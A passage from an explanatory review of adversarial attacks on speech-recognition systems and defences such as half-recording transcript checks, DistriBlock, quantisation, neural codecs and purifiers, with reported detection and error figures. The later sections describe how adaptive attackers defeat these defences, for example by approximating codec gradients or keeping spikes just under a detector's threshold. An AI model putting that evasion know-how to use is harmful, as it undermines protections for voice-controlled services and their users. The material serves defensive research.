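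Tak and colleagues built RawBoost to improve the detection of spoofed voices, meaning synthetic or converted speech, over phone lines. Impulsive noise alone reduced their detector's equal error rate from 9.5% to 6.1%. The equal error rate is the error rate at the setting where the detector misses fake voices as often as it rejects real ones. The other two kinds of artificial distortion helped less on their own. The researchers suggest the method might also suit speech recognition, but they did not test this.

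### Comparing half a recording with the whole

Optimised perturbations may contain no sudden jumps, so some detectors examine the recogniser's output instead. In *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2018) proposed transcribing the first half of a recording separately and comparing the result with the beginning of the full transcript.

An attack can be detected by transcribing the first half of a recording separately and using the word error rate between that text and the full transcript as a suspicion score. For one unaltered recording, the full transcript was "then good bye said the rats and they went home", and the first half gave "then good bye said the raps", which nearly matches the start of the full transcript. For an attacked version, the full transcript was "hey google please cancel my medical appointment", but the first half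 gave "he goes cancer".

Researchers often measure such detectors by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a random attacked recording receives a higher score than a random clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect detection gives 1. Against Carlini and Wagner's targeted attack on DeepSpeech, the method achieved an AUC of 0.936 on Common Voice and 0.930 on LibriSpeech.

Abdullah and colleagues then tested the detector on the Kenansville attack, using 266 attacked and 534 clean recordings and Google's service as the recogniser. They altered the whole of each attacked recording and assumed that the attacker did not know about the detector. The AUC was 0.527, barely better than guessing.

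The likely reason is that Kenansville has no target text. A targeted perturbation must produce a particular sentence, and its effect on a word can depend on changes elsewhere in the recording, so cutting the audio disrupts it. Kenansville removes weak components by the same rule throughout, so the first half contains the same damage whether or not the second half follows. The recogniser therefore tends to make the same mistakes in the first half when it transcribes that half alone as when it transcribes the full recording.

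The recognizer produced no text for one in five attacked recordings, whether they were whole or cut in half. Two empty transcripts match perfectly, so the detector would treat these recordings as clean. Abdullah and colleagues excluded them, and including them would have lowered the AUC further. In practice, a simpler check could flag speech that produces no text.

Pizarro and colleagues got better results when they repeated the test on seven other recognisers, with an average AUC of 0.78 for the strongest version of Kenansville. Heavy damage may make the transcripts so unstable that cutting the recording changes the errors. Their own detector, DistriBlock, scored 0.90 or 0.92, depending on the version. It measures how widely the recogniser spreads its probability over possible outputs at each time step, because with attacked audio there is often no output that is clearly the most probable.

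A detector with a good AUC can still raise many false alarms. On the three untargeted attacks tested, the most accurate version of DistriBlock classified 74% of recordings correctly but flagged 42% of the clean ones. A service that rejected every flagged recording would turn away too many clean ones to be usable.

Neither detector seems well suited to catching a single altered phoneme. If the alteration is in the second half of the recording, the first half is clean and its transcript matches the same part of the full transcript. If it is in the first half, both transcripts probably contain the same error. DistriBlock's scores are mostly averages over the recording, which would weaken the effect of a brief disturbance, although some versions use the highest or lowest value instead. Neither team tested changes this short.

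### Training on Kenansville-style audio

Abdullah and colleagues' small keyword recognisers became less accurate on clean speech after adversarial training. The researchers made the training audio by deleting every frequency component weaker than a set percentage of the strongest. The table shows how accuracy in recognising ten keywords fell as they raised that percentage.

| Components deleted from the training audio | Accuracy on clean speech |
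|---|---|
| None | 85% |
| Below 2% of the strongest | 78.6% |
| Below 4% | 70.2% |
| Below 8% | 57.2% |
| Below 16% | 47.4% |
| Below 32% | 37.8% |

At the harshest setting, the training audio kept only components within 10 dB of the strongest, so it probably sounded little like ordinary speech.

The authors called this experiment preliminary and warned against inferring trends from it. They said a proper study would need many more recordings and a range of training settings. They also counted an attack as a failure once its distortion passed a cautious limit for human understanding, although people might still have understood some of that audio.

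### When the attacker knows the defence

Many defences process the audio before recognition. If C is that processing step, an attacker who does not know about it looks for a perturbation that fools the recogniser f alone. One who does know can instead solve

maximise ℓ(f(C(x + δ)), y)

and so find changes that still cause errors after processing. Researchers call this an adaptive attack. Developers can't rely on keeping a defence secret, and a test with an unaware attacker shows only that the defence disrupts perturbations made without it in mind.

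Yang and colleagues found that rounding every sample to a multiple of 256 reduced the success of Alzantot and colleagues' genetic attack on command words from 84% to 2%, with almost no loss of accuracy on clean clips. Yang's team then attacked DeepSpeech with Carlini and Wagner's method, adapting it to each defence. The table gives the results for 50 LibriSpeech recordings.

| Processing before recognition | Success of the adaptive attack | Peak of the perturbation, relative to the speech |
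|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary attack) | – | −36 dB |
| Median filter | 98% | −24 dB |
| Halving the sampling rate, then restoring it | 92% | −21 dB |
| Rounding to multiples of 256 | 98% | −11 dB |

The median filter, which removes isolated spikes, hardly stopped an attacker who had planned for it. But the defences forced the attacker to make louder changes, which people are more likely to hear. Adding noise is another simple defence, but it worked less well against the sparse perturbations described earlier than against those that altered every sample.

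The half-recording test's AUC also fell, from 0.936 to 0.607, when an attacker optimised the whole recording and its first half together. Cutting the recording at an unpredictable point raised the AUC to 0.889, but an attacker who prepared for three possible cuts lowered it to 0.785. According to Pizarro and colleagues, other researchers evaded the test in 2020.

Most versions of DistriBlock performed no better than chance, on average, against attacks adapted to evade it. The adapted perturbations were much louder, however, so Pizarro and colleagues filtered the audio and checked whether the transcript changed. This identified 88% to 97% of recordings correctly, depending on which version of DistriBlock the attack targeted. They did not also adapt the attack to the filtering, so an attacker who knew about both steps might do better.

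### Neural codecs and purification

Neural audio codecs compress speech by replacing short stretches of it with entries from learned codebooks. The first codebook gives a rough version, and each later one encodes part of what the previous ones missed. Using only a few codebooks may remove a faint perturbation along with some of the speech, while using many preserves both.

In *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026) tested this defence on small versions of Whisper and wav2vec 2.0. The table gives word error rates for an attacker who ignores the codec and can change each sample by at most a thousandth of the recording's peak.

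| Processing before recognition | Whisper | wav2vec 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| None, clean audio | 5.3% | 3.9% |
| None, attacked audio | 38.5% | 10.1% |
| MP3 | 19.6% | 17.5% |
| Opus | 19.2% | 16.7% |
| EnCodec (neural) | 10.5% | 5.7% |
| DAC (neural) | 11.1% | 6.3% |
| Mimi (neural) | 8.9% | 5.2% |

The neural codecs removed most of the attack's effect. At similarly low data rates, MP3 and Opus reduced Whisper's errors, but wav2vec 2.0 made more errors with them than under the attack alone.

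The researchers then let the attacker take the codec into account. This is difficult because a codec chooses the nearest codebook entry. If the entries are 0 and 1, then 0.40 and 0.41 both become 0, so the gradient is zero. A common workaround is to calculate gradients as if the codec left the audio unchanged. With perturbations five times larger, this attack produced a Whisper error rate of only about 7% for all three neural codecs, which is lower than the rates in the table. An attacker who knows about the codec can always ignore it and do at least as well as one who doesn't, so the low rate shows that the workaround was a poor attack.

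A better method replaces the choice of one entry with an average of all entries, weighted toward the closer ones. In the example, 0.40 becomes 0.450 and 0.41 becomes 0.455, so the attacker can see which direction helps. The program gradually shifts more weight to the closest entry until the result approximates the real codec. This attack caused far more errors when the codec used a small or moderate number of codebooks. It also largely removed the advantage of a moderate number, which had seemed best against the unaware attacker. Prescott and colleagues conclude that the best setting depends on the attack, and they do not claim that their attack is the strongest possible.

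Diffusion purification adds noise to mask a perturbation, then uses a generative network to remove the noise. In *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* (2026), the diffusion purifier AudioPure was the best defence against a new attack, but the word error rate was still 21.6%. With an ordinary speech denoiser, Whisper's error rate was 97% under the new attack and mostly 7% to 16% under two earlier attacks.

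Purifiers also differ in how well they withstand adaptive attacks, which are designed to get past the defence. *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026) tested several on software that checks a speaker's identity rather than transcribing speech. Under adaptive attack, the equal error rate was 10% with AudioPure and 53% with another purifier, compared with 69% under an ordinary attack with no defence.

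An attacker could adapt spikes too. Suppose the detector in the nine-sample example flagged jumps above 2,100, which is three times the median. Keeping each spike just below that limit would avoid detection but reduce its energy by about 13 dB. An attacker could also avoid a check for identical values by slightly varying the samples in a replaced phoneme, and the original sound would still be missing.
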